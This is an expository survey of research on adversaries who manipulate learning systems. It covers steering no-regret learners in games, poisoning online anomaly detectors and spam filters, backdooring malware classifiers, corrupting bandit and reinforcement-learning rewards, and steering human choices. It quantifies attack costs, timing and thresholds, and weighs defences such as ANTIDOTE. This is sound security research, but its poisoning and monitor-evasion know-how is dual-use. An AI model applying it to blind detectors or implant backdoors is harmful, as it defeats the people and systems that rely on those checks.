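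*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes a standard method for turning any low-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret. According to Mansour and colleagues, this method can keep total swap regret to about √(TN log N) over T rounds with N actions, so the protection may take a long time to arrive. Ignoring constants, a learner with 3 actions needs about 33,000 rounds to bring its swap regret below an average of 0.01 per round, and a learner with 1,000 actions needs about 69 million.

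Adapting quickly to recent events does not always protect a learner from exploitation. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) discusses an algorithm with low regret on every stretch of rounds, however the adversary behaves. An adversary can still exploit it in a game with three actions on each side, by switching whenever the learner puts all its weight on one action. This earns the adversary about 1/2 per round, compared with a Stackelberg value of 1/3.

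A bidder with a fixed budget has to choose between spending now and saving for later, and no algorithm can guarantee it low regret against every opponent. Fikioris and colleagues still built a learner that resists manipulation under a budget. It forecasts the payoffs and costs of its actions, and corrects the forecasts separately for each kind of response it makes. An adversary can then gain only about √T more than it could by committing openly to a plan with at most two phases.

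Several well-protected learners can also be vulnerable together. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers sellers whose pricing programs all face the same marketplace owner. Even if each program has no swap regret, the owner may profit from manipulating them jointly. The paper gives algorithms that prevent this if every seller uses them. However, the algorithms must solve for an equilibrium among the sellers in every round, and if a widely held assumption about computation is true, no efficient method can avoid that difficulty in general.

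Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, strengthen the case for using an algorithm with low swap regret. They show that in some games another algorithm does at least as well as multiplicative weights against every possible opponent and much better against some. No algorithm improves in this way on one with low swap regret. But they also cite work on contracts in which both sides benefit when the learner can be manipulated, so this susceptibility is not always a defect.

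### What the adversary must know and compute

An adversary can steer a learner without knowing its exact algorithm, since Deng and colleagues' strategy works against every mean-based learner. But the adversary does need to know the learner's payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) describes two games that differ only in those payoffs. Whatever method the adversary uses, some low-regret learner keeps the adversary's payoff well below the Stackelberg value in one of the two games.

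This protection is fragile, because an adversary who knows something about the update rule may be able to work out the learner's payoffs. Zhang and colleagues show how to do this for a two-action learner that improves its payoff at every step, and for a common family of algorithms with known step sizes. Many real targets also have goals that are no secret, as with a spam filter, which everyone knows is supposed to catch spam.

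Finding the best manipulation can be extremely hard. Deng and colleagues described the problem as steering a point whose coordinates are the learner's totals for each action. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) proves that, unless P = NP (which would mean that a large class of apparently intractable problems has fast solutions), every efficient method of planning against multiplicative weights falls well short of the best plan in some games, by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The proof uses games in which finding a near-optimal plan would solve a version of the travelling salesman problem. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends the result to a broad class of mean-based learners and to adversaries that randomise.

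These results give defenders little reassurance, because they concern the hardest games, whose number of actions grows with the number of rounds, and because an adversary needs only a profitable plan, not the best one. Such a plan can be simple. In Deng and colleagues' game, the adversary changes strategy only once, and Braverman and colleagues' seller can set all its prices in advance.

### How much an adversary can extract

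In games where the two sides' interests partly coincide, the gain can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, as it does in Deng and colleagues' game. It is much smaller in zero-sum games, but *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that an adversary who knows the update rule can still collect a surplus about as large as the learner's regret. Part of this surplus comes from playing one fixed strategy while the learner slowly discovers which of its actions are bad. This part is proportional to 1/η, so a slow learner loses more. The adversary can also alternate between actions to exploit the learner's delayed reactions, which yields a surplus proportional to ηT that is larger against a fast learner.

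The learner does best with a learning rate that balances the losses from slowness and overreaction. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants that depend on the game, it can lose about 1,000 points through slowness at a rate of 0.001, or through overreaction at a rate of 0.1. At a rate of 0.01, it can lose about 100 points from each, or a hundredth of a point per round.

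## Proofs of how far planted data can move a learner

Unlike a player in a repeated game, who learns from payoffs, a detector usually learns from the data that passes through it. An adversary who supplies some of that data can shift the boundary of what the detector accepts. For simple detectors, researchers have proved how far the boundary can move and how many planted items it takes to move it.

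The simplest adaptive detector represents each item as a point, averages past points, and flags any new point further than a radius r from the average. For a web request, the coordinates might record how often each short sequence of bytes occurs. Only accepted points enter the average. The adversary wants the detector to accept a harmful input that lies outside that radius, and can add points but can't change or delete existing ones.

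An accepted point moves the average towards itself by 1/n of the distance between them, where n is the number of points in the average. The detector rejects points outside the normal region. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) proves that the adversary moves the average furthest towards the harmful input by placing a point on the edge of this region, at distance r from the average, in a straight line towards that input. The edge moves with the average, so the adversary can place the next point slightly further out.

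### How memory changes the cost

Nelson and Joseph analysed a detector that keeps everything in 2006. Each new point then counts for less than the one before, and i planted points move the average by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, where n is the number of points at the start. To move it D radii, the adversary needs at least

n(e^D − 1)

planted points. Kloft and Laskov studied detectors that keep a fixed amount of data, n points' worth. Each planted point then moves the average by r/n however many came before, so the adversary needs only nD of them. For n = 1,000 the numbers are:

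| Distance to move, in radii | Planted points if the detector keeps everything | Planted points if its memory is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

The exponential growth makes a large difference only over long distances. The harmful web requests in Kloft and Laskov's tests all lay less than 0.2 radii outside the normal region, and at that distance keeping all past data barely increases the number of points an attacker must plant. Keeping all past data also prevents the detector from adapting to honest change, which defeats the main purpose of learning online, as Kloft and Laskov (2010) noted in an earlier version of their paper.

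It makes little difference which old data the detector drops. Dropping the oldest point or a random one still leads to linear growth. In simulations with 100 stored points, the average also moved linearly when the detector dropped the stored point nearest to the new one, even though this rule looks safer because it keeps the stored data varied. When the data had many coordinates, the average moved faster under this rule than under the simplest one.

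Forgetting old data makes a detector easier to shift, but the shift also fades sooner. Suppose an adversary moves the detector's average by 0.18 radii and then stops, and the detector accepts the next 5,000 points, all of them honest. The shift shrinks to about 0.001 radii if the detector has a fixed memory of 1,000 points, and to about 0.035 radii if it keeps everything. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, a long memory gives the shift higher persistence.

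### When the adversary controls only part of the data

So far every new point has come from the adversary. If only a share ν does, honest points keep pulling the average back. On average, each new point adds ν/n radii to the shift and removes a fraction (1 − ν)/n of the shift so far. Kloft and Laskov show that after i points, honest ones included, the expected shift in radii is

(1 − c_i) × ν/(1 − ν), where c_i = (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i

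Here c_i is the fraction of the possible movement that remains. It starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero, so the shift approaches a ceiling of ν/(1 − ν). With n = 1,000 and ν = 5 percent, the average moves about 61 percent of the way to the ceiling in the first 1,000 points and 99 percent in the first 5,000.

The ceiling is about 0.053 radii for a share of 5 percent, 0.25 for 20 percent and 1 for 50 percent. An adversary who needs to move the average two radii must control more than two thirds of the data, and with a smaller share even endless patience fails. (Strictly, this is a limit on the expected shift, but random variation around it becomes negligible when the memory is large.)

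The proof assumes that the radius is fixed, that the adversary knows the detector's exact state, and that honest points are independent and centred on the original average. It also assumes that the detector accepts every honest point, however far the average has moved. Honest data that drifts towards the harmful input could move the average past the ceiling.

The formula also assumes that the adversary's share of traffic is constant, which is unrealistic if honest traffic varies. If an adversary sends 100 requests an hour, that is 5 percent of the total during the day, when honest users send 1,900, but 50 percent at night, when they send only 100. With a memory of 1,000, five such hours at night move the average by about 0.39 radii, more than seven times the daytime ceiling. With a memory of 10,000, the same five hours move the average by only about 0.05 radii. A longer memory therefore helps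 against an adversary who teaches during quiet hours, although it doesn't change the ceiling for a constant share.

### False alarms and real web traffic

As the average moves, some honest points fall outside the normal region. The detector rejects them, so they no longer pull the average back, and the adversary's effective share rises. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule that returns the detector to a safe state whenever it rejects more than a fraction α of honest data. If honest data is also symmetric along the direction of the attack, the ceiling becomes

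(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

This is about 0.058 radii for ν = 5 percent and α = 0.5 percent, only slightly above the earlier 0.053. Operators need a reliable estimate of the false-alarm rate to apply the rule. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new data, for 24 hours, for example, before the detector learns from it.

They tested the theory on web requests recorded over ten days at a German research institute, with 20 known exploits as the harmful inputs. When the adversary supplied all the new data, replacing between 2 and 35 percent of the detector's 250 stored points was enough to get an exploit accepted, depending on the exploit. When honest requests were mixed in, the formula predicted that the adversary would need to supply between 5.5 and 15.2 percent of the traffic. For the most distant exploit, predicted to need 15.2 percent, the simulated attack failed at 14 percent and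 succeeded at 16. For the nearest, predicted to need 5.5 percent, it failed at 4.5 and succeeded at 6.

By the formula, an adversary with 16 percent of the traffic, facing a learner with a memory of 1,000, would reach the most distant exploit after about 3,300 requests, some 535 of them planted. With 14 percent, the adversary would never reach it. Kloft and Laskov argue that such shares could be exorbitantly expensive on highly visible sites. But on a site with 10,000 honest requests a day, an adversary would need to plant only about 1,900 a day to reach 16 percent.

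In these formulas, the effort needed to teach the learner depends on how far the harmful input lies from normal data, not on how much damage it does. An extremely damaging input therefore takes little effort to prepare for if it looks almost normal.

### Teaching as a control problem

An engineer who steers a machine chooses inputs that move it from one state to another at the lowest cost. Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, describes poisoning in the same way. The state is the learner's current model w, each training item u is a control input, and the learner's update rule determines the next state. The adversary chooses the items to minimise

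(final cost of w) + (sum of the costs of each u)

The final cost is high if the learner doesn't end up where the adversary wants it, and the running costs represent effort and the risk of detection. For the averaging detector, the state is the average, each planted point might add 1 to the running cost, and the final cost is infinite unless the detector accepts the harmful input. The adversary incurs the running costs during the teaching phase, and the final cost depends on what it stands to gain in the exploitation phase, so higher stakes justify longer or more careful teaching.

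As a general defence, Zhu suggests limiting the adversary's control over the learner. He acknowledges that stating the problem doesn't solve it, because real learners have complex update rules that the adversary may only partly know.

In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) use this view to limit the average harm that an adversary can do by watching the learner and adapting every planted item. They give each state of the learner a score. If the immediate harm plus the expected change in the score is at most B in every state and for every item the adversary may plant, the average harm over a long run can't exceed B, because the changes in the score cancel out. They compute such limits for estimates of an average and for linear classifiers, and use them to decide how much noise or other damping to add to the learner's updates. Like a bound on regret, such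 a limit doesn't rule out a ruinous loss at a moment the adversary chooses.

Their version of the averaging problem also suggests a way to lower Kloft and Laskov's ceiling. The adversary in it picks points from a set that doesn't move with the average. If that set extends one radius from the honest average, the expected shift can't exceed ν radii, so an adversary with half the data could move the average by half a radius instead of a full one. A detector could get this benefit by checking new training data against a fixed standard.

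### When to plant the data

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) studies classifiers that adjust their weights after every example. The adversary knows the whole data stream in advance and can alter a limited number of examples within a permitted range. In the semi-online attack, the adversary cares only about the final classifier, while in the fully online attack it cares about the total harm over the whole stream. The semi-online attack is closer to an adversary who waits for one valuable decision.

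In experiments with streams of 400 examples, including spam and images, the best place to alter examples depended on how the learner's step size changed. When the step size stayed constant or shrank slowly, the semi-online attacks mostly altered examples near the end of the stream, so an adversary who knows the date of the big decision may need only a short teaching phase just before it. When the step size shrank quickly, the attacks concentrated on the start, because early examples had a lasting influence.

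The most effective method overall for fully online attacks was "teach-and-reinforce", which can alter a block of examples at the start and then others at regular intervals. Semi-online attacks appeared to be easier, probably because one classifier depends on fewer examples than a sequence of classifiers does.

Learners with quickly shrinking steps were the most vulnerable. Kloft and Laskov's detector also takes shrinking steps if it keeps everything, yet it is then harder to move. It starts with n clean points, whereas Wang and Chaudhuri's adversary can alter the first examples in the stream, and a long memory protects a learner only if its early data is clean. Wang and Chaudhuri recommend methods in which no classifier depends heavily on a few examples, such as averaging the weights from the most recent half of the stream, but they did not test this defence.

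### A threshold in attack strength

Gradual teaching can have a sudden effect. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, analyse a learner that receives correct labels from a "teacher" while an attacker shifts those labels towards a target of its own. The attacker balances the distance between the learner and the target against the cost of altering labels. Its strength s is high when alterations are cheap. For a linear learner that updates on large batches, the best attack eventually moves the learner a fraction

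s/(1 + s)

of the way from the truth to the target.

Suppose the target is to get every yes-or-no answer wrong. At s = 0.9, the learner has moved 47 percent of the way to the target. Its scores are about 5 percent of their proper size, but they all have the right sign, so its accuracy is still 100 percent. At s = 1.1, it has moved 52 percent of the way, every sign is wrong and its accuracy is zero. A routine test that counts only right and wrong answers would give no warning, but a test of how strongly the learner favours its answers would show the decline.

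The change is smoother with small batches, but the attack is more efficient because the attacker can fit each alteration to particular examples. At s = 1, a learner that updates on single examples moves 75 percent of the way on average, instead of 50. Margiotta and colleagues found similar collapses in accuracy when neural networks classified handwritten digits and pictures of cats and dogs. In the simpler models, an attacker that looked only one step ahead did nearly as well as one that knew all the future data.

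These attackers could usually alter every label, which few outsiders can do. An attacker who reaches only a tenth of the labels in large batches needs ten times the strength for the same effect, and must push those labels far beyond their normal range. If the system accepts only valid labels, an attacker with a tenth of them can move a linear learner at most a tenth of the way, and the collapse does not happen.

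### Learners that stop checking

A bandit learner repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the reward of the one it chose, as when a website picks which article to show. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studied an attacker who alters those rewards before the learner receives them. To promote a poor option, the attacker lowers the rewards of all the others. The learner soon tries them only rarely, so the attacker seldom has to intervene. Raising the poor option's rewards would require intervening in almost every round.

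The total amount of tampering grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so extending an attack from 10,000 rounds to 10 million raises it by roughly 75 percent. In one simulation, the learner chose the target 9,994 times in 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 times without the attack. Against another common algorithm, the attacker tampered heavily near the beginning and little afterwards.

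*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* assumes that the attacker can intercept every reward and change it by any amount. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, replace this with something an outsider could do, which is to add a limited number of fake records, such as one-star reviews from invented customers. They prove that if an option has N records and its average is far enough below the target's, a standard learner will, with high probability, not choose it again before round

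e^(Nδ²)

where a larger δ requires a larger gap between the averages. For example, a restaurant with 40 genuine ratings averaging four stars and 40 fake one-star ratings has an average of 2.5. If that is low enough for δ = 0.5, the learner won't recommend the restaurant again until about round 485 million.

The averaging detector keeps receiving honest data that corrects it, but the bandit learner stops collecting the data that would correct it, so its false belief can persist with no further effort from the adversary. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) shows that an attacker can make any low-regret bandit algorithm choose the target in nearly all rounds, while the average amount by which the attacker alters the feedback per round shrinks towards zero.

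### Learners whose loss grows with the corruption

With some algorithms, the damage grows at most in proportion to C, the total amount by which an adversary alters the rewards. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) gives an algorithm for two options whose regret is at most about C times a factor that grows logarithmically with the number of rounds. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) improves on this with an algorithm for which corruption adds at most about KC to the regret, where K is the number of options. It also reports that some extra loss of order C is unavoidable.

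An adversary who wants to cause a loss of 10,000 across ten options must therefore make alterations totaling at least about 1,000, ignoring constants. Against the learners that Jun and colleagues attacked, a total that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds is enough. But Zeng and colleagues point out that the robust algorithms usually face a weaker adversary, who must decide on each alteration before seeing the learner's choice.

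Researchers have extended this work to learners that take account of the situation, such as a website that knows something about each visitor. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) cites a 2022 algorithm with the best possible regret for linear problems of this kind, about

d√T + dC

where d is the number of features that describe each choice and T is the number of rounds. With 10 features and a million rounds, ordinary learning accounts for a regret of about 10,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Corruption of 100 adds about 1,000, and the adversary's contribution matches that of ordinary learning only when C reaches 1,000.

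## Laboratory attacks on detectors, game-playing programs and people

Researchers have also attacked learners that are too complicated for exact bounds. The best-documented experiments are on the network monitor that Huang and colleagues describe, which relearns every week what normal traffic looks like.

### How junk traffic turns a monitor

The monitor watched Abilene, an American research network with 12 sites. Every five minutes it received 54 readings of traffic volume, covering both directions of the 15 links between sites and the traffic entering and leaving each site. Traffic from one site to another often crossed several links, so many of the readings rose and fell together. The monitor used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which the readings varied most. Four directions accounted for most of the normal variation. The monitor split each new set of readings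 into a part along those four directions and a remainder, and raised an alarm if the remainder was large.

The adversary's bursts of junk make traffic more variable on the route it plans to flood. PCA finds the directions in which traffic varies most, so those directions turn towards that route. Suppose a flood has size 100. If it lies at a right angle to everything the monitor treats as normal, the remainder is the full 100. If the junk has narrowed that angle to 30 degrees, the remainder is 50, and at 10 degrees it is about 17.

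Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, measured how well this works. Their adversary controlled some of the traffic entering the network at one site and could add traffic but not delay or remove any. The researchers added junk to a week of real traffic from August 2004, trained the monitor on it, and simulated floods in the following week. They repeated this for each of the network's 144 routes, flooding the route in every five-minute interval, for a total of about 290,000 floods per test. The monitor missed 3.67 percent of the floods when it was trained on the same week without the junk.

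| Teaching phase | Extra traffic on the links along the route | Floods missed |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 3.67% |
| one week | 10% | 28% |
| one week | about 18% | 50% |
| three weeks | 5% more each week | 50% |
| three weeks | 15% more each week | over 70% |

These figures are for an adversary who sees only the traffic on the link where the junk enters. The adversary sends junk only when that link is busier than average, and sends more the busier it gets. Random bursts were less effective. An adversary who knew the present and future traffic on every link could raise the miss rate to 38 percent with 10 percent extra traffic, but an outsider is unlikely to know that much.

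An earlier abstract, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), gave a slightly lower figure of 24 percent for the one-week attack with 10 percent extra traffic. It also reported that 4 percent extra traffic doubled the miss rate, and that keeping more than four directions did not protect the monitor.

After a week of preparation, the adversary has a 28 percent chance of success and can try again five minutes later. If attempts were independent, three of them would give a 63 percent chance that at least one flood went unnoticed. Failed attempts would raise alarms, however, so repeated attempts suit an adversary who needs only one success and doesn't mind being discovered afterwards.

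The junk traffic also lowered the monitor's false alarm rate, so an operator who judged the monitor by that rate would have thought it was improving. But with 20 percent extra traffic, it was hardly better than guessing at telling floods from normal traffic.

On some routes, an attacker could hide a flood without first teaching the monitor anything. Even after training on clean data, the monitor missed nearly all floods between Chicago and Los Angeles, because traffic on those routes already lay close to the directions it had learned as normal. Teaching the monitor is therefore most useful to an adversary who has a particular target in mind.

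### Several weeks of teaching

In the slow version of the attack, which Rubinstein and colleagues call Boiling Frog, the adversary sends a little more junk each week. At the end of each week, the current monitor removes everything it flagged, and the next monitor trains from scratch on what is left. Earlier junk can still affect the new monitor, because a monitor that has learned to tolerate some junk leaves it in the next one's training data.

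When traffic grew by 1, 2 or 5 percent a week, the monitor rejected only about 5 percent of the junk throughout. When it grew by 15 percent a week, the monitor rejected much more at first, but after about a month the rejection rate fell to the level seen with slower growth. By then the monitor had learned from so much junk that it no longer recognised junk. Rubinstein and colleagues consider growth of 2 to 5 percent a good compromise between speed and secrecy for an adversary.

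*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009) concludes that a gradual attack needs much less junk traffic and takes only moderately longer. The saving may be smaller than this suggests. If weekly increases of 5 percent compound, the links carry almost 16 percent more traffic than usual by the third week, close to the 18 percent that a one-week attack needs for the same miss rate. The clearer benefit is that traffic never rises much from one week to the next.

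The comparison also mixes real and simulated data. The one-week attacks used real traffic, while the slow attacks used simulated weeks with the same daily and weekly rhythms. Rubinstein and colleagues had six months of real traffic, but it changed so much that the monitor often performed badly from one week to the next even without an adversary. They argue that stable data is the easiest case for the monitor, so an attack that succeeds there is strong evidence of a weakness. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether a steady 5 percent rise would have the same effect among the larger swings of a real network, which might hide the junk traffic or undo its effect on the monitor.

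The taught weakness also has very low persistence, in Axelrod and Iliev's terms, unless the adversary keeps sending junk. The monitor trains on a single week of data, so if the junk stops, the next training set will be nearly clean and most of the weakness will probably disappear. In the experiments, the flood always came in the week after the last junk. An adversary who didn't know when the big opportunity would come would have to keep sending junk until it did, with a growing risk of discovery.

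### How much ANTIDOTE recovered

PCA is easy to manipulate because it measures variation by variance, which squares every deviation and so gives a few extreme readings a large influence. Rubinstein and colleagues' replacement, ANTIDOTE, instead uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the readings from their median. An adversary needs to control about half the data to move this measure as far as they like.

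Suppose readings are normally spread evenly from 2 below average to 2 above it, and an adversary turns a tenth of them into bursts of 50. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, rises from about 1.2 to 15, while the median absolute deviation rises only from 1 to about 1.1. The bursts therefore do little to turn ANTIDOTE towards the route that carries them. ANTIDOTE also uses medians to set its alarm threshold, so extreme readings can't push the threshold up.

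At any level of junk in the one-week attack, ANTIDOTE missed roughly half as many floods as the original monitor. With 10 percent extra traffic, that would cut the miss rate from 28 percent to about 14 percent, still almost four times the original monitor's rate on clean data. The improvement looks larger when the alarm threshold can vary. With 10 percent junk, ANTIDOTE could still catch nearly all floods with few false alarms, which the original monitor could not do at any threshold. ANTIDOTE did slightly worse than the original on clean data and better once the junk reached 5 percent.

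The miss rates measured for ANTIDOTE are probably too favourable, because Rubinstein and colleagues designed their junk traffic to fool PCA. The version that did the most damage to PCA did the least to ANTIDOTE. Random bursts, the weakest attack on PCA, were relatively more successful against ANTIDOTE because they split the data into two groups, and no single set of directions fits both well. An adversary who knew that the operator had installed ANTIDOTE would look for junk that works better against it.

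### Blocking one important email

An adversary can also attack a spam filter through the user-sorted mail it learns from. The open-source filter SpamBayes scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the scores. An adversary can send spam that contains a whole dictionary, so that the filter learns to associate ordinary words with spam. In Rubinstein's thesis, *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, such messages made up 1 percent of the training mail and caused the filter to block 40 percent of legitimate mail. Huang and colleagues expect many users to then turn the filter off, which is what a spammer wants.

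The attack on a single expected email, such as a rival's invitation to bid for a contract, is closer to teaching a system in order to exploit it at one high-stakes moment. Members of the same research group tested this attack by training the filter on 10,000 emails, with and without 101 added attack messages. When the adversary could guess half the words in the target email, the filter trained with the attack messages classified more than 90 percent of the targets as spam or as doubtful.

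Huang and colleagues explain that this works so well because the scores of rare words rest on little evidence, so a few attack messages can change them completely. Common words have appeared thousands of times, so their scores barely move. An unusual email about a one-off deal tends to contain many rare words, so it may be easier to block than routine correspondence.

The group also designed an attack with the opposite aim, getting spam into the inbox. The adversary sends harmless text, such as newspaper articles, with the same technical headers that its later spam will carry. If the user files these messages as legitimate, the filter learns to associate the headers with legitimate mail and lets the later spam through. The researchers thought this attack less practical than the others because it depends on users treating unwanted but harmless mail as legitimate.

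### Detectors in industrial plants

Operators of water plants and factories also use detectors that retrain on recent data. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tried gradual teaching on one such detector in *Can't Boil This Frog* and found it much harder to poison. Their detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. After training on normal readings from sensors, pumps and valves, it rebuilds normal readings accurately and abnormal ones badly, so a large error suggests an attack.

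The adversary controls one or more sensors. In one scenario, it wants to report that a full tank is nearly empty, so that the plant keeps filling the tank until it overflows. This false reading would normally raise an alarm, so the adversary starts with readings that are only slightly false. Because these raise no alarm, they are included in the next round of training. The adversary then moves in steps towards the reading it needs.

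Kravchik and Shabtai assumed an adversary with full knowledge of the detector, including its weights and retraining schedule. One of their two methods works backwards through the training process to calculate how a small change in a planted reading would alter the finished detector. It then retrains the detector with the planted reading and tests it. If the next planted reading would raise an alarm, the method returns to the last one that did not and takes smaller steps. With artificial signals, the poisoning could hide only certain types and sizes of attack. With recorded data from a water-treatment testbed, the detector withstood the poisoning for all ten relevant attacks.

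A year later, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) reported that the two methods worked on both artificial and real plant data. The detector was again an autoencoder and the adversary had full knowledge, so the different result on real data probably comes from details such as the detector's settings or the choice of attacks to hide. Together, the papers show that such poisoning is possible but doesn't work for every attack. They don't support the first paper's broader conclusion that detectors for physical systems are more robust than those in other fields.

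The network experiments are easier to reconcile with the failures of 2020. An attacker can mislead PCA by adding variable traffic along one route, without disturbing the rest of the network. In a plant, the readings are physically linked. A falling water level should go with an open outlet or an idle pump, so a false level conflicts with the other sensors unless the attacker controls those too. The poisoned detector must also keep accepting normal data, because a wave of false alarms would reveal the attack. With PCA this happened to be easy, since its false alarms became rarer as the junk traffic increased.

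However, the alarm rule can help the adversary. To avoid reacting to brief spikes, the detector in these studies raises an alarm only if the error stays above the threshold for a whole window of readings. With a window of ten, nine large errors in a row followed by a small one cause no alarm. An adversary therefore only has to teach the detector to rebuild one reading in every ten well, rather than the whole attack.

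Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, then tested the idea in a simulation of a chemical plant, which, unlike recorded data, responds to false readings. If a poisoned sensor reports slightly low pressure, the controller changes a valve, and the change shows up in other readings. This can make the poisoning easier to detect and the attack less effective. The teaching phase may also damage the plant, which would give the operators another reason to investigate.

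If the adversary doesn't know when the detector retrains, Kravchik and colleagues suggest estimating the longest plausible interval and spacing the planted readings further apart than that. This can greatly lengthen the teaching phase, since twelve steps that would take twelve weeks with weekly retraining take a year if the adversary has to allow for monthly retraining.

### When more poisoned data backfires

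*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies a defence with two learners. A classifier labels each program as malicious or harmless. A second learner, the drift detector, sends the 500 programs least like the training data to human analysts. A malicious program gets through only if the classifier labels it harmless and it isn't among those 500.

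The adversary in this experiment planted a backdoor by adding a fixed pattern of features to harmless programs and uploading them to public services that security companies use for training data. Analysts correctly labelled these programs harmless. After retraining, the adversary added the same pattern to malware, hoping the system would treat it as harmless too. The adversary knew only 10 percent of the original training data and had to practise on its own copies of the models. Yang and colleagues ran each attack 30 times and varied the number of poisoned programs, using the runs with less poison as the comparison for those with more.

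Beyond a certain point, adding more poisoned programs could make the attack less successful. The drift detector used an autoencoder, which reduced each program to as few as eight numbers and then rebuilt it from them. To rebuild many poisoned programs accurately, the autoencoder had to keep them apart, and there wasn't enough room among the ordinary harmless programs. It therefore moved programs with the pattern to a separate region. Malware with the pattern also landed far from the harmless programs, so the drift detector flagged it as strange. The effect was clearest with Android programs, which had almost 17,000 features to reduce to so few numbers.

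An adversary who sees only the classifier might keep adding poisoned data because each addition seems to help. But a second learner with a different aim can flag the excess, and the adversary may not know how much will trigger a warning.

The experiment covers only one round of retraining, and Yang and colleagues added only the adversary's programs to the new training data to isolate their effect. In practice, new ordinary programs would arrive as well, and retraining would continue for months, so the results give little evidence of how long such a backdoor would last. The allowance of 500 human inspections is also more generous than it may seem. The month of Android data contained 406 malicious programs, so analysts could have caught all of them if the ranking had been perfect.

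### Teaching a program how to act

A reinforcement learner chooses actions, receives rewards and gradually settles on a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) study what an adversary would have to do to teach such a learner a policy of the adversary's choice. The adversary knows the environment but not the learner's algorithm, and can change either the rewards or how likely each action is to lead to each situation.

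For a learner that plans with known rewards, they prove that the adversary can always succeed by changing the rewards. The target policy has to beat every alternative by some margin ε in average reward per step. Checking every alternative would be hopeless even in small problems, since with 10 situations and 4 actions there are more than a million. Rakhsha and colleagues show that the adversary needs to check only the policies that differ from the target in a single situation, of which there are 30. For each of these, it is enough to lower the reward of the different action by

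(the alternative's lead over the target in average reward + ε) / (how often the situation occurs under the alternative)

if the result is positive.

Suppose an emergency occurs once in 1,000 steps, whatever the learner does. There are two responses, and the reward for the right one is 50 higher than for the wrong one, so a policy with the right response earns 0.05 more per step. With ε = 0.01, the adversary can make the wrong response optimal by lowering the reward for the right one by 0.06/0.001 = 60. It could also lower that reward by 30 and raise the reward for the wrong response by 30. The rewards in all other situations can stay the same, so a test that never includes the emergency would not reveal the change.

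In this example, the adversary has to tamper with the rewards for the emergency itself, so it isn't teaching in quiet times. If the learner discovers those rewards by experience, it meets only about ten emergencies in 10,000 steps, and the adversary has to intervene in them. The theorem shows that rewards can teach almost anything, but not that rewards in low-stakes situations can teach a mistake that appears only in high-stakes ones.

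Rakhsha and colleagues also study a learner that starts without knowing the rewards and has low regret. They find that, under mild conditions, an adversary can make the share of steps in which the learner departs from the target policy shrink towards zero. The attack works because the learner keeps trying to maximise its reward, and the adversary has made the target policy the most rewarding one. Changing where actions lead is harder than changing rewards and is sometimes impossible, but it may be the more realistic option for an outsider. For example, a trader can influence a shop's stock by placing orders but can't edit the shop's accounts.

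*Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2023) gives the adversary much less power, letting it only attach a message to what the learner sees. The message doesn't hide anything, alter the rewards or affect what happens next, so a learner could safely ignore it. The adversary practises against many simulated learners to find out which messages shape their training. In simple control tasks, the adversary could use messages during training to make a learner responsive to them, then send different messages during testing to control its actions.

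This attack is closer to a lesson that an adversary teaches and later exploits. The adversary needs no access to rewards, but it needs many practice runs on similar learners. These are easy to get in a simulated task but harder to get against a company's private system. The adversary must also still be able to send messages when it wants to use its influence.

### Steering people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used a similar method on people, who also learn from rewards. They trained a neural network to imitate how people had behaved in a task, trained an adversary against this imitation, and then let the adversary interact with real participants.

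In one task, participants chose repeatedly between two options, and the adversary's goal was to steer them towards one. Before each choice, it set which options, if any, would carry a reward, but it had to give each option 25 rewards over 100 trials. Participants chose the target option about 70 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if neither option had an advantage. The adversary did this by placing many of the other option's rewards on trials in which the participant was unlikely to choose that option, so the participant rarely received them.

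An auditor who only counted rewards would have found the two options equally good. In a second task, participants had to press a key for some symbols and not for others. The adversary caused about a quarter more errors by arranging the order of the symbols.

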